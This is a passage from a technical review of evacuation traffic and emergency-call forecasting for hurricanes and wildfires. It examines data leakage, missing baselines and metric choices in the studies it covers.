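Forecasting where congestion will form requires more than two detectors. Rahman and Hasan forecast traffic flow at 806 detectors during Hurricane Irma, and Rashid and colleagues did the same at 766 detectors during Hurricane Ian. Both teams trained a model on a summer of ordinary traffic, tested it on the evacuation, and then adjusted it by transfer learning.

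| Test | Irma: R² | Irma: RMSE | Ian: R² | Ian: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.98 | 227 | 0.95 | 356 |
| Evacuation, before transfer learning | 0.21 | 1,441 | 0.55 | 1,084 |
| Evacuation, after transfer learning | 0.94 | 400 | 0.89 | 514 |
| The same, with Facebook data | – | – | 0.93 | 393 |

The most reliable evacuation result for Irma is the one in which the model performed badly. The ordinary traffic data ended on August 31, 2017 and the evacuation data began on September 4, so the model could not have learned from the hours it was tested on. It forecast commuting almost perfectly but was nearly useless in the evacuation, where its RMSE rose more than sixfold and its R² was 0.21. Sharing information between detectors hardly helped, since an LSTM without it scored an R² of 0.16.

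When Rahman and Hasan trained one model on ordinary and evacuation hours together, R² rose only to 0.33. The 120 evacuation hours made up about 5% of the training data, so the model could keep its average error low by fitting the ordinary hours. Transfer learning worked much better because it trained a separate part of the model on the evacuation alone.

The score of 0.94 needs care because flows in the data ranged from 50 to 11,247 vehicles an hour, and part of that variation is the difference between quiet and busy stretches of road. A forecast that gave each detector its own average would account for some of it. Rahman and Hasan compared their model only with other neural networks, none of which they adjusted by transfer learning, so the study doesn't show how much better the final model is than a forecast of "the same as now" or "the same as yesterday".

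They report a percentage error below 8% at every horizon, but their formula divides each error by the sum of the observed and forecast flows, which gives roughly half the usual percentage error. If 1,000 vehicles pass and the forecast was 1,170, the usual percentage error is 17%, while theirs is 170 / 2,170, or 7.8%. Rashid and colleagues divide by the average of the two flows instead, so their figures for Ian (below 13% without Facebook data and below 6% with it) are on a different scale.

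The model's largest errors for Irma came after the storm changed path, when a manager would most want a forecast. Rahman and Hasan say that traffic shifted between highways so suddenly that the model forecast too much traffic in some places and too little in others.

The Facebook data appear to have cut the error for Ian by almost a quarter, from 514 to 393, but the model received information that nobody could have had at the time. The researchers divided Facebook's eight-hour totals into hourly figures in proportion to traffic on the whole network. For example, a forecast made at 1 p.m. for the hours from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. used Facebook figures for 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., which came from the block ending at 7 p.m. Calculating those figures required all the movements and traffic counts up to 7 p.m., including those from the six hours the model was supposed to forecast.

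Rashid and colleagues used traffic from the whole network, not from nearby detectors, so that the Facebook figures wouldn't just copy the local counts. That doesn't solve the timing problem. A fair test would use only blocks that had already ended, and the improvement might well be smaller.

### How the answers can leak into training

Leakage happens when information about the test hours gets into the training data, as with the Facebook figures. It can also come from the way researchers cut a continuous record into examples.

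For Irma and Ian, each example is a 12-hour window, with six hours of input followed by six hours to forecast. A new window starts every hour, so neighboring windows share 11 of their 12 hours. In this timeline, each column is an hour, "in" marks an input hour, and "out" marks an hour to forecast.

| Window | 6 a.m. | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Noon | 1 p.m. | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
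| Training | in | in | in | in | in | in | out | out | out | out | out | out | | |
| **Test** | | in | in | in | in | in | in | out | out | out | out | out | out | |
| Training | | | in | in | in | in | in | in | out | out | out | out | out | out |

For the test window, the model must predict traffic from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. The first training window contains the actual traffic for the first five of those hours, and the second contains it for the last five. If researchers randomly assign 80% of windows to training, a test window has about a 96% chance of having at least one such neighbor in the training set.

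Both evacuation models take the number of hours left before landfall as an input, which makes it easy for a network to memorize traffic from the storm it was trained on. Each value occurs only once in a storm, so it works as a timestamp. A large network can learn how heavy traffic was at a certain detector 50 hours before landfall and reproduce that figure when a test window covers the same hour. In the next hurricane, traffic 50 hours before landfall will be different.

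Random assignment also weakens a safeguard against memorizing. Researchers normally set aside a third group of examples, called the validation set, and stop training when the error on it starts to rise. If the validation windows overlap the training windows too, the validation error can keep falling while the network memorizes the storm.

The studies differ a good deal in how they handled this. An epoch, in the table, is one pass through the training data.

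| Test | How the researchers divided the data | How they chose when to stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew and Irma, two detectors | By time: first 80%, last 20% | Best number of epochs for each horizon; no separate validation set described |
| Ordinary traffic before Irma | At random, ten times: 90% training, 5% validation, 5% test | When validation error stopped falling |
| Irma, 806 detectors | 80%, 10% and 10%; method of selection not stated | When validation error stopped falling |
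| Ian, 766 detectors | At random, ten times: 80%, 10% and 10% | Not stated |
| Kincade Fire | By time: each new day was the test | After 50 epochs without improvement |

The Ian study is the clearest case of leakage. In an early version of their paper, Rashid and colleagues say that they "randomly shuffled" the windows, and their example shows two neighboring windows that start an hour apart. Shuffling let them use windows from both days despite the nightly gap in the Facebook data, but it left them with very little to test on. If each window has to fit into one day's 16 hours, there are only five possible starting times a day, or ten windows in all, and a tenth of that is one window. Repeating the test ten times with different selections doesn't remove the leakage, because the test window overlaps with training windows every time.

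The researchers could have run a cleaner test by training the model on September 26 and testing it on September 27, with the missing night as a gap between them. That would have shown whether the first day of an evacuation can help forecast the second.

It isn't clear whether the same problem affects the Irma evacuation score, because Rahman and Hasan describe random splits for the ordinary traffic but don't say how they selected the evacuation hours for testing. If they selected them at random, the R² of 0.94 partly measures how well the model fills in missing hours of an evacuation it was trained on. If they used the last 10%, the test covers only about 12 starting hours at the end of one evacuation. With six hours to forecast at each of 806 detectors, those starting hours produce about 58,000 forecasts, but the forecasts all describe the same half-day or so and are far from independent.

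Roy and colleagues avoided random windows, but they seem to have chosen when to stop training using the same hours on which they then scored the model. They tried up to 3,000 epochs and picked the best number for each horizon and set of inputs, and they describe no validation data separate from the training and test data. For the LSTM with all ten inputs, the chosen number ranged from 2 to 2,354, which suggests chance had some influence. Choosing this way favors whichever version happened to suit the test hours, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low.

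### Retraining every day during a fire

A model can also learn from the disaster it forecasts without leakage if it uses only data from earlier days. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this on the Kincade Fire in *Situational-aware multi-graph convolutional recurrent network (SA-MGCRN)*. The fire started in Sonoma County, California, on October 23, 2019, destroyed 374 structures and led to the largest evacuation in the county's history.

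Their data came from the phones of 4,894 people, about 1% of the county's residents. The researchers counted a stop whenever a phone stayed within 100 meters of a place for at least five minutes, and a trip between each stop and the next. They then scaled up the trips that began in each census tract, a small area used for population counts, to the tract's whole population. Suppose a tract has 4,000 residents and normally 80 active phones. If those phones make four trips in an hour, the estimate is 4 / 80 × 4,000, or 200 trips. One more trip would raise it to 250.

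This measure is closer to evacuation demand than a detector count, because it records trips where they begin, before the cars reach a bottleneck. But it covers all trips, including errands and commuting. In the worst congestion, the five-minute rule could also make a car that barely moves for five minutes look as if it had stopped and set out again.

The researchers checked their estimates against a county travel study, and the shares of trips from each city matched closely, with a correlation of 0.96. That check used ordinary weekdays, so it doesn't show that the phone data represented the people who evacuated.

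The model links census tracts that have similar residents and surroundings, and processes the sequence of hours with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. It also takes in the weather, the distance to the fire, the evacuation orders and the change in the number of active phones. It forecasts trips an hour at a time. Zhang and colleagues retrained it at the end of each day and tested it on the following day, repeating this 14 times. They also simulated delays of 24 and 48 hours in receiving the phone data, a real problem with commercial providers.

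The table gives the mean absolute error in trips per tract per hour. The random forest is an older machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Forecast | No delay | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' model | 77 | 81 | 86 |
| Random forest | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| LSTM | 88 | 92 | 94 |
| Historical average | 94 | 97 | 99 |

These results are less impressive than the scores for Irma and Ian but more believable. The model's error is 18% lower than that of the historical average and 8% lower than that of the random forest. With phone data two days old, the model does slightly worse than a random forest with current data, so an agency might gain as much from faster data as from a better neural network. The error is still large compared with the average of about 188 trips per tract per hour, though travel from such a small area is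 hard to forecast with so few phones.

The model also missed the busiest hour in a tract that Zhang and colleagues use as an example. That hour was at 5 a.m. on October 27, when officials issued the order that covered the most people, 186,651. The model's forecasts improved later as it learned from more days of the fire.

The retraining schedule helps explain the miss. For each test day, the researchers validated the model on the previous day and trained it only on earlier days. The model that forecast October 27 had therefore trained on data through October 25. According to the study, officials issued the first mandatory order at 10 a.m. on October 26. The model received evacuation orders as an input, but its training data included no examples of how people respond to one.

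A single fire also makes it hard to tell causes apart. When the researchers removed one input at a time, removing the weekend indicator increased the model's error the most, by about 3%, and removing the evacuation orders and warnings increased it by 2.6%. But the biggest orders came on Saturday and Sunday, October 26 and 27, so some of the weekend effect the model learned after that was probably due to the fire.

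### Too little data, and too late

The researchers defend this design mainly on the grounds that evacuation data are scarce. Roy and colleagues thought that a separate model for each hurricane might do better, but so many sensors failed that they couldn't collect enough data to train one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may have missed the extremes because it had only 624 training examples.

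Rahman and Hasan list the lack of data from other hurricanes as a limitation, Rashid and colleagues call for tests on several hurricanes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other fires. Even so, Rashid and colleagues tell practitioners that the model can be trained on ordinary traffic and past evacuations and then used in future hurricanes, though their study doesn't test this.

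Scarce data is a good reason to train on part of an evacuation, but not to choose the test hours at random, because splitting the hours by time requires no extra data. Researchers can prevent any overlap between training and test data by leaving out only the 11 windows that straddle the boundary. For Irma, that would remove about a tenth of the evacuation data.

Rafi and Hasan's practical objection, that there may not be enough data or time to retrain a model during an evacuation, is more serious. It comes from the same research group as the Florida studies in this section, all of which Samiul Hasan co-wrote. The Kincade study suggests that computing time is the smaller problem, at least for one county. Each epoch took about 0.4 seconds, so 500 epochs would take less than four minutes, although testing different settings would take longer.

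Waiting for the data is harder to avoid. Transfer learning for Irma used 80% of the 120 evacuation hours, or four days of data. An agency that began collecting on September 4 would have had that much by the end of September 7. The storm's projected path shifted just afterward, so the model would have learned from an evacuation centered on the east coast as the heavier traffic was moving to the west.

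## Models tested on a disaster they had not seen

An agency can use a model trained before a disaster begins without waiting for data from that disaster. The accuracy of the model's forecasts will then depend on how closely the new disaster resembles the earlier ones. An unseen-event test measures that accuracy by scoring the model on a disaster left out of its training data.

### How much one disaster differs from the next

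Traffic moves differently in an evacuation, and the size of the change varies between disasters. For the 2019 Kincade Fire, Rohaert, Kuligowski and Ardinge analyzed 69,116 readings from 24 locations and found that vehicles traveled about 3.5 km/h slower than on routine days, in both light and dense traffic. Janfeshanaraghi, Rohaert and Ronchi found a drop of 7.5 km/h in the 2020 Silverado Fire. In the 2020 Glass Fire, Rohaert, Janfeshanaraghi and colleagues found only a slight reduction in speeds and flows on US 101, and background traffic mattered more than in the Kincade Fire.

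Roads can also carry fewer vehicles during a wildfire. In their Los Angeles study, Rafi and Hasan cite estimates that capacity fell by about 5% in the Kincade Fire and by 14.2% on Interstate 5 in the Silverado Fire. If a highway can normally carry 8,000 vehicles an hour, a 5% loss lowers the limit to 7,600 and a 14.2% loss lowers it to about 6,860. Even with an exact count of the people who wanted to leave, a model trained on the normal limit could forecast 400 vehicles an hour too many under the Kincade loss and about 1,140 too many under the Silverado loss. Correcting the model with the Kincade data would remove only about a third of the Silverado error.

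People's responses differ more from one disaster to the next than the roads do. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* describes a comparison of phone location data from hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck Florida 13 days apart in 2024. In the three days before landfall, travel out of the region rose by 29% for Milton but only 5% for Helene, despite evacuation orders.

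Much of that contrast reflects differences between the places the storms hit. Milton mainly hit coastal areas that are used to hurricanes, while Helene did most of its harm inland, as far north as Virginia, and the coastal counties in its path responded more strongly than the inland ones. For a model of Florida's highways, the difference would be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a forecaster who assumed that people would respond to Milton as they had to Helene could have been badly wrong.

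### From eleven hurricanes to Milton

Rafi and Hasan trained their hurricane model on 11 storms, from Hermine in 2016 to Helene in 2024, and tested it on October 7 and 8, 2024, during Milton's evacuation. The data for each storm covered ten days, hour by hour, so the model also learned the change from normal conditions to an evacuation. They also trained a separate model on the six storms before Hurricane Ian and tested it on Ian, using data from September 26 and 27, 2022.

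| Forecast horizon | Milton: RMSE | Milton: R² | Ian: RMSE | Ian: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 281 | 0.96 | 258 | 0.96 |
| 3 hours | 457 | 0.89 | 414 | 0.90 |
| 6 hours | 547 | 0.83 | 486 | 0.85 |
| All six hours together | 460 | 0.89 | 413 | 0.89 |

This is good evidence that hurricane evacuations in Florida have enough in common for a model to learn from. The training data included nothing from the test storm, so this test avoids the leakage that weakens the earlier Ian study. The result also held up in a larger evacuation. Rafi and Hasan count about 5.0 million people under evacuation orders for Milton and 2.9 million for Ian, yet the overall RMSE was about a quarter of the average flow in both storms.

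The forecasts were less accurate on the two main escape routes. For forecasts made six hours ahead during Milton, R² was 0.78 on I-4 eastbound and 0.74 on I-75 northbound, compared with 0.83 for the whole network. The longer-range forecasts sometimes fell short of the peak at the I-75 detector that Rafi and Hasan plot as an example, and sometimes overshot it at the I-4 detector.

The percentage errors also need converting to a common scale. Rafi and Hasan report an 11.2% error for Milton using the Irma study's formula, which gives roughly half the usual figure. The error is 22.4% on the scale used in their Los Angeles study.

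Both test storms hit Florida's west coast and sent people along the same two highways. The data cover 12 storms, including Matthew and Dorian, which threatened the east coast. Rafi and Hasan could have tested the model on each storm in turn after training it on the other 11. That would have shown how accurately the model forecasts an evacuation up I-95 and how much its error varies from storm to storm.

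### How many hurricanes are enough?

Rafi and Hasan trained the model on Helene alone, then on Helene and Debby, and so on back to 2016, testing it on Milton each time. The error mostly fell as they added storms, but it changed little after the fifth or sixth. They conclude that five or six recent hurricanes may be enough.

The order of the storms may also explain why the improvement leveled off. Going backward from Milton, the fifth storm is Ian, which also came ashore on the west coast and filled I-4 and I-75. By that point, the model had been trained on an evacuation much like Milton's. If this is the reason, an agency needs data from a storm that resembles the next one, even if it already has data from six others.

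The Ian test doesn't settle this, because its six training storms included Irma, which also sent heavy traffic up I-75. Adding the storms in several random orders, or leaving Ian out, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Which design improvements are real?

Rafi and Hasan attribute part of the model's accuracy to redrawing the graph every hour as detectors drop out. A version with a fixed graph had an RMSE of 502 for Milton, so the redrawn graph reduced the error by 8.4%. For forecasts six hours ahead, the reduction was 10.6%.

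Rafi and Hasan's own earlier results cast doubt on this. In January 2026, they published the multi-graph model, which uses both distances and travel times, and tested it on the same two days of Milton. Several of the rival models have rather different errors in the two studies.

| Model | RMSE in the January 2026 study | RMSE in the November 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 481 | 540 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 537 | 509 |
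| Fixed graph with LSTM | 480 | 502 |
| Redrawn distance graph with LSTM | 483 | 460 |
| Multi-graph model | 426 | – |

(A convolutional network detects patterns by sliding small filters along the data.) In the January study, the redrawn graph did slightly worse than the fixed one. The models in that study also received crash records, the number of lanes and the day of the week, but better inputs can't fully explain the results, because two of the four competing models did better there and two did worse.

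Some of the difference is probably due to chance. A neural network usually starts training from random weights, so training the same design twice gives somewhat different errors. Neither study reports how much the results vary between runs. Results for the same kind of model differ by 59 vehicles an hour between the two studies, so a gain of 42 from redrawing the graph is weak evidence that redrawing it helps.

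The multi-graph model has a larger advantage, at least over its rivals in the January study, and that advantage is at the longer horizons. It did slightly worse than the November model one hour ahead (an RMSE of 294 versus 281) but better six hours ahead (495 versus 547). Its overall R² was 0.90 for both Milton and Ian.

Rafi and Hasan describe this R² as "90% accuracy", which is misleading. The average percentage error was 25% for Milton and 33% for Ian. For forecasts of Ian made six hours ahead, it was 42%. Quiet hours push these percentages up, but a manager who hears "90% accurate" will reasonably expect most forecasts to be within about 10% of the true value.

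Like the Irma study, the two hurricane studies compare their models only with other neural networks, not with a simple baseline. Rafi and Hasan have also tested more than a dozen designs on the same two days of traffic. Milton was new to each model, but the researchers had already seen how earlier designs performed on it and could keep whichever one happened to suit it.

The test also did little to challenge the method for handling failed detectors, because it covered only October 7 and 8, before the share of missing records jumped from about a third to 51.6% on October 10. The share had been steady until then, which suggests that storm damage didn't cause most of the earlier gaps. The master map combines detectors from eight years of hurricanes, and some are probably permanently out of service.

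### The Los Angeles fires

Rafi and Hasan's wildfire test was harder in principle. They trained a model only on ordinary Los Angeles traffic from October to December 2024 and tested it on 37 hours of the January 2025 fires, starting at 11 a.m. on January 7. The Palisades Fire had begun half an hour earlier, and the Eaton Fire began at about 6:18 that evening. The two fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures and killed 31 people.

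The model's R² was 0.96 and its RMSE was 435 across the network. This RMSE is hard to reconcile with the errors the researchers list for each of the six hours ahead, which average 487 if weighted equally. The researchers take the results as evidence that patterns learned from routine traffic can support forecasts in a wildfire.

An R² of 0.96 is suspiciously high, because the Irma model also learned from ordinary traffic and its R² in the evacuation was only 0.21. One rival model tested in Los Angeles combined a graph network with an LSTM, much as the Irma model did, and also scored 0.96, with an RMSE only 2.7% higher than the new model's. The most likely explanation is that the Los Angeles test was easier. Irma's evacuation changed traffic across most of Florida, while the fires changed it most in a few parts of a very large urban network. The study area, District 7 of the state highway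 department, covers Los Angeles and Ventura counties, and most of its 1,820 detectors were far from either fire.

The overall scores reveal little about such a case. Suppose traffic flow has a standard deviation of 2,000 vehicles an hour across 100 detectors, and a model is exactly right at 95 of them but off by 1,500 vehicles an hour at the five near the fire.

- The average squared error is 5 × 1,500² / 100, or 112,500.
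- The RMSE is the square root of that, or 335.
- R² is 1 − 112,500 / 2,000², or 0.97.

Both scores are better than the real model's, although the forecast is useless at all five detectors near the fire.

Rafi and Hasan give separate results for the three highways closest to the fires. US 101 and I-405 are nearest to the Palisades Fire, and I-210 is nearest to the Eaton Fire.

| | Average flow | R², 1 hour ahead | R², 6 hours ahead | Percentage error, 6 hours ahead |
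|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,649 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 12% |
| I-405 | 4,529 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 9% |
| US 101 | 4,247 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 14% |
| I-210 | 2,725 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 25% |

Rafi and Hasan attribute the high percentage error on I-210 partly to its lighter traffic. This is fair, because the six-hour RMSE was only slightly higher there than on US 101 (861 versus 839). But the average error was 545 vehicles an hour on I-210 and 414 on US 101, even though I-210 carried about a third less traffic. These figures are averages over long highways, so the errors near the fire may have been larger. It is also unclear how much of the error was due to the fire, because they don't report how well the model forecasts I-210 on an ordinary day.

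A simple baseline would help here too, such as last autumn's average for the same weekday and hour. If that average also gave an R² above 0.9, the network's score would be unimpressive. Values from the same hour a week earlier would make an unfairly weak baseline for January 7 and 8, because they would come from New Year's Eve and New Year's Day.

The forecasts also leave out the streets where the evacuation was worst. *Learning from the Palisades Fire*, by the traffic-data company INRIX, describes more traffic than the roads could carry and some people abandoning their cars to flee on foot. Many of the abandoned cars were on Sunset Boulevard and nearby local roads. The model forecasts only the main lanes of highways, so it could have been accurate at every detector and still missed the congestion on these streets.

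### A method that needs no training

A different approach is to forecast from the current trend alone. *APSO-enhanced algebraic derivative estimation approach for real-time traffic flow prediction* (2026), a study supported by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses recent counts to estimate how fast traffic is rising or falling and projects that change forward. In the simplest case, if a detector counts 2,000, 2,200 and 2,400 vehicles in three successive periods, the forecast for the next period is 2,600.

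It is hard to decide how many past counts to use. A method that uses only a few reacts quickly to a surge but may treat a random fluctuation as a trend, and using more smooths out the fluctuations but slows the reaction. At every step, the Oak Ridge method chooses the number of past counts, or window, that keeps both the average and the variance of its recent errors low. It finds that window by particle swarm optimization, which tries many settings at once and moves them toward the best ones found so far.

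On important road sections during the January 2025 California fires, this method forecast traffic more accurately than an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When traffic departs from its usual pattern, what a trained model learned from ordinary weeks can make its forecast less accurate, while the last few counts already reflect the change. An agency could also use the method on a newly installed detector, for which the Los Angeles model has no learned location numbers.

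Beating an LSTM doesn't show that the method would beat Rafi and Hasan's Los Angeles model. Their own LSTM did poorly in the same fires, with an RMSE of 617 compared with the full model's 435. The method also only extends the current trend, so it can't anticipate the morning rush. Nor can a trend continue indefinitely, since traffic that rises by 200 vehicles an hour every hour will soon reach the road's capacity. The method is best suited to short horizons, where it would be a good addition to the baselines missing from the other studies.

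### Inputs known only afterward

A test on an unseen disaster can still give a model information that nobody had at the time, such as the exact time and place of landfall. Rafi and Hasan call the place "projected" and plot each storm's projected track from official advisories issued about two days before landfall. They don't say that the landfall time was a forecast, so the model was probably given the time remaining until the storm's actual landfall.

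For Milton, this can't have helped much on the second test day. Scientific American's *Hurricane Evacuations Are Becoming More Challenging* (2024) reported that, as of October 8, the storm was forecast to make landfall on Florida's west-central coast late on October 9. It came ashore there that evening, so a forecaster would have entered nearly the same numbers. The effect on the first test day is less clear. If the projected location came from an advisory issued two days before landfall, that advisory dates from the evening of October 7, when most of the day was over.

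Other storms are harder to predict, as the conventional forecasts for Isaias showed. A model trained on perfect countdowns has seen no examples in which the countdown was wrong. Rafi and Hasan could measure how much such errors reduce accuracy by replacing the countdown with the forecast that was current at each hour. The advisories are in the same public archive they used to plot the tracks.

The landfall dates in the data also need checking. Milton's is listed as October 10 and Helene's as September 27, each a day later than the date given by Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health. Both storms came ashore late in the evening, so the later dates may be in Universal Time, which was four hours ahead of Florida time. If the traffic data were in local time, the model's countdown to landfall could be four hours off. The data also give landfall dates for Matthew and Dorian, although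 both passed Florida offshore. For those storms, the model must have counted down to something else, perhaps the closest approach.

Two smaller problems could also make the results look better than they should. One input marks whether a day belongs to the evacuation period, which officials might not know at 1 a.m. if they issue the first orders that afternoon. Rafi and Hasan also filled in missing counts with a statistical model fitted to each detector's data, apparently using the whole ten-day record, including hours after the missing one. The Los Angeles model avoids the problem with landfall and evacuation inputs because it uses no information about the fires.

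Rafi and Hasan write that managers could use the hurricane model as soon as a storm forms and its projected path is available. But the model forecasts only six hours ahead, so a run five days before landfall would mostly predict ordinary traffic.

### Carrying people's behavior over to Hurricane Ida

Simulating households can give a longer warning if people make their decisions in much the same way from one storm to the next. Bian (2025), in *Testing the Hurricane Evacuation Modeling Package (HEMP)*, tested this for New Orleans. The package predicts whether and when people leave using a statistical model fitted to survey data from Hurricane Gustav in 2008, and where they go using one fitted to survey data from Hurricane Floyd in 1999.

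Bian applied these models to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of households that matches census figures, for four parishes (Louisiana's counties) around the city. The simulation covered the 72 hours before Hurricane Ida's landfall in August 2021 and used officials' actual evacuation decisions. Bian then compared the results with a post-storm survey of residents.

| | Survey after Ida | Earlier models, with only income updated for inflation | After retuning |
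|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households that left | 49% | 52% | 44% |
| Of those, left 3 days before landfall | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 days before | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| 1 day before | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| On the day of landfall | 13% | 20% | 12% |

The column for the earlier models shows how they performed on a disaster they had not seen. They predicted the share of households that left to within three percentage points, but predicted too many late departures. For every 100,000 households that evacuated, they placed a net 19,000 in the last two days instead of the two earlier days. Forecasts based on these departure times would underestimate traffic at first and overestimate it just before landfall.

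Bian improved the timing by retuning the curve that relates people's decisions to the storm's distance, and argues that live storm forecasts could supply the new settings. But in this test, the curve was based partly on the days survey respondents said they had left, which nobody knows before landfall. A live forecast could supply only the distance. One day before landfall, Ida was 550 miles from New Orleans and Katrina was 350 miles away.

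Retuning also changed the overall simulated share who left from three points too high to five points too low. The target is itself uncertain, because Bian elsewhere reports that 68% of respondents from seven parishes in the area left. Against that figure, the simulation was 16 points too low before retuning and 24 points too low afterward.

The models predicted too many evacuees in Baton Rouge and in central and northern Louisiana. Early forecasts had Ida heading straight for Baton Rouge, so Bian marked every destination in the state as dangerous. This raised the predicted share going to other places and states from 37% to 46%, closer to the survey's 51%. People had acted on the forecast they saw at the time, so a model that uses the storm's true path may do worse than one that uses a mistaken forecast.

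Bian also compared simulated traffic with counts from four detectors, trying 20 settings for how drivers choose their routes. With the setting Bian judged best, the hourly RMSE ranged from 257 vehicles on US 90 westbound to 683 on I-10 westbound, or between 33% and 66% of the average flow at each detector. Rafi and Hasan's six-hour RMSE for Milton was 30% of the average. Bian chose the setting by comparing it with Ida's own counts, so an agency that had to choose in advance might have done worse. But the simulation covers three days and needs no traffic counts from the storm.

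It does need data on ordinary traffic, and Bian used counts from the same hours a week earlier. The actual counts stayed very close to these for the first 30 of the 72 hours. The earlier counts alone would have been a good forecast for that period, which makes the lack of such a baseline in the neural-network studies more serious. Evacuation traffic became clearly visible only in the last day, when the simulated flows were too low on I-55 northbound and I-10 westbound. Bian suggests this was because people from outside the four parishes were using the same highways.

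## Forecasts of emergency calls, searches and requests for help

Traffic models forecast the movements of people who leave, but emergency managers also have to prepare for calls from people who stay. To adjust staffing, they need a forecast of those calls one to three days ahead. Researchers seem to have published few tests of such forecasts in disasters. A careful comparison of neural networks for forecasting emergency calls covers only ordinary days, and the developer of a 911 call forecast trained on hurricane data gives no error figure.

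### Ordinary days in Quebec

Fass and Ziou (2026), in *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, used about 600,000 ambulance calls, an average of 273 a day, from two regions of Quebec between 2012 and 2017. They trained every method only on years before 2017 and tested it on 2017, which avoids the leakage that random splits cause.

They compared an LSTM with TimeGPT, a transformer pretrained on about 100 billion data points from fields such as energy, finance and weather. They also tested SARIMAX, a much older statistical method that forecasts from recent days and the same weekday in earlier weeks. The table gives each method's average error in calls per day when it used only past call counts.

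| Method | Next day | Next seven days |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 19.3 | 22.6 |
| Average of the last seven days | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| TimeGPT | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| LSTM | 27.3 | 26.9 |

The LSTM did worse than a simple seven-day average, and TimeGPT's results never differed significantly from that average. SARIMAX was the best of the four, and its next-day forecasts missed by more than 20% on only 1.4% of days. In *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting*, Fass, Ziou and Auclair-Fortier (2026) tried more elaborate averages on the same calls, and the errors were again about the same as TimeGPT's. They tuned these averages on the test data, so the averages probably look slightly better than they are.

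Adding weather, population and income data improved some methods and made others much worse. The LSTM's error over seven days rose to 43.7 calls a day. A simpler neural network was off by 607 calls a day, more than twice the actual number of calls. One reason may be that population and similar figures change only once a year, so five years of data give a network just five values to learn from. The models also appear to have received the recorded weather for the day they were forecasting, when a real call center would have only a weather forecast.

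These results provide little evidence about disasters. Fass and Ziou left out holidays, when calls are more erratic, and even the busiest day in the full record had 469 calls, 1.7 times the average. A daily total can also hide a surge that lasts a few hours. During the Chattanooga flood of August 2025, the 911 center received 163 emergency calls between 6 p.m. and 7 p.m., about triple the usual number, and 230 in the next hour, according to Firehouse's *Artificial Intelligence Call Takers Helped 9-1-1 Center During History Chattanooga, TN, Flooding* (2025).

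In *Knowledge discovery from emergency ambulance dispatch during COVID-19*, Rashed, Kodera and colleagues applied an LSTM to ambulance dispatches in Nagoya, Japan, during the pandemic. A pandemic lasts long enough for a model to learn from its early months, but a hurricane's surge in calls may end within a night.

### Calls during a hurricane

RapidSOS, which supplies data to 911 centers, built a model to predict, up to 72 hours before landfall, when and where calls will surge. Its *Hurricanes, wind speeds, and 911 call volumes* (2025) says the model was trained on calls to Florida centers in the paths of hurricanes Milton, Beryl, Idalia, Ian and Ida, which can't be quite right because Ida struck Louisiana. The model also uses wind data from Reask, which produces both storm forecasts and reconstructions of past storms.

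RapidSOS reports that its model slightly overpredicted the surge across Florida. The company doesn't say how large the errors were, whether it left the test storm out of training, or whether the test used winds forecast in advance or reconstructed afterward. Any of these could change how useful the model looks. The company suggests that calls fell short of the prediction partly because many people had left the state. If so, a forecast of evacuation demand would help forecast calls.

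Calls hardly changed where gusts stayed below about 100 km/h and rose once gusts reached 100 to 120 km/h. This suggests that a 911 center could plan extra shifts from the official wind forecast alone, and a neural network would have to improve on that simple baseline to be worth using.

Calls reached nearly eight times their usual level as Hurricane Helene crossed Florida, and almost 40 times at some centers. These ratios are high partly because Helene and Milton both arrived at night, when the centers normally get few calls. A center that usually gets one call every 15 minutes would reach a 40-fold increase with only 40 calls in that time, so managers need the number of calls to plan shifts. They also can't count on borrowing staff from neighboring centers, because those in Largo and Pinellas County had their surges at about the same time.

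Researchers have tended to measure demand for other helplines after the event. In *Trends in 2-1-1 Calls During Public Health Emergencies, Overall and By Gender*, Landis, Fischer and colleagues (2023) examined how calls to 211, which connects people with social services, changed in Broward County after Hurricane Irma and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Using NYC 311 Call Center Data to Assess Short- and Long-Term Needs* (2021) found that in the two weeks after Hurricane Sandy struck, 15.6% of calls to 311, New York's line for city services, were about the storm. A few storm-related inquiries were still arriving in 2020, more than seven years later. The researchers searched for the words "Hurricane" and "Sandy", so they would have missed a call about a fallen tree if nobody had recorded that the storm caused it.

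### Detecting plans to leave

People sometimes announce on social media that they are about to evacuate, which could warn managers before traffic detectors count their cars. In *Identifying Hurricane Evacuation Intent on Twitter*, Li, Hasan and Culotta (2022) tested this on tweets from Hurricane Irma. They searched for words such as "evacuate" and "leaving", kept the tweets that seemed to come from Florida, and labeled 5,000 of them by hand as showing a plan to leave, a plan to stay, or neither.

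Li and colleagues then trained several classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The best, a transformer language model called BERT, chose the right label 83% of the time. That is close to the limit for this task, because two of the researchers agreed on the labels for only 84 of 100 sampled tweets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 80%, and they used it for the rest of the study because it was easier to interpret.

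The number of tweets about leaving had a correlation of 0.61 with traffic on I-75 and I-95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Keyword matches without the classifier had a correlation of only 0.35, so sorting the tweets clearly helped. With the classifier, the correlation was still 0.58 after the researchers removed the daily cycle, so it doesn't just reflect people driving and tweeting less at night.

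Tweets about leaving peaked late on September 5, the day before officials issued the first evacuation orders. In a survey of 645 residents, the most common day to leave was September 8. A three-day warning would be early enough for almost every decision in South Carolina's timetable. But Li and colleagues compared tweets with traffic in the same three-hour periods, which doesn't test whether tweets can give that warning. A test would compare each day's tweets with traffic one, two or three days later.

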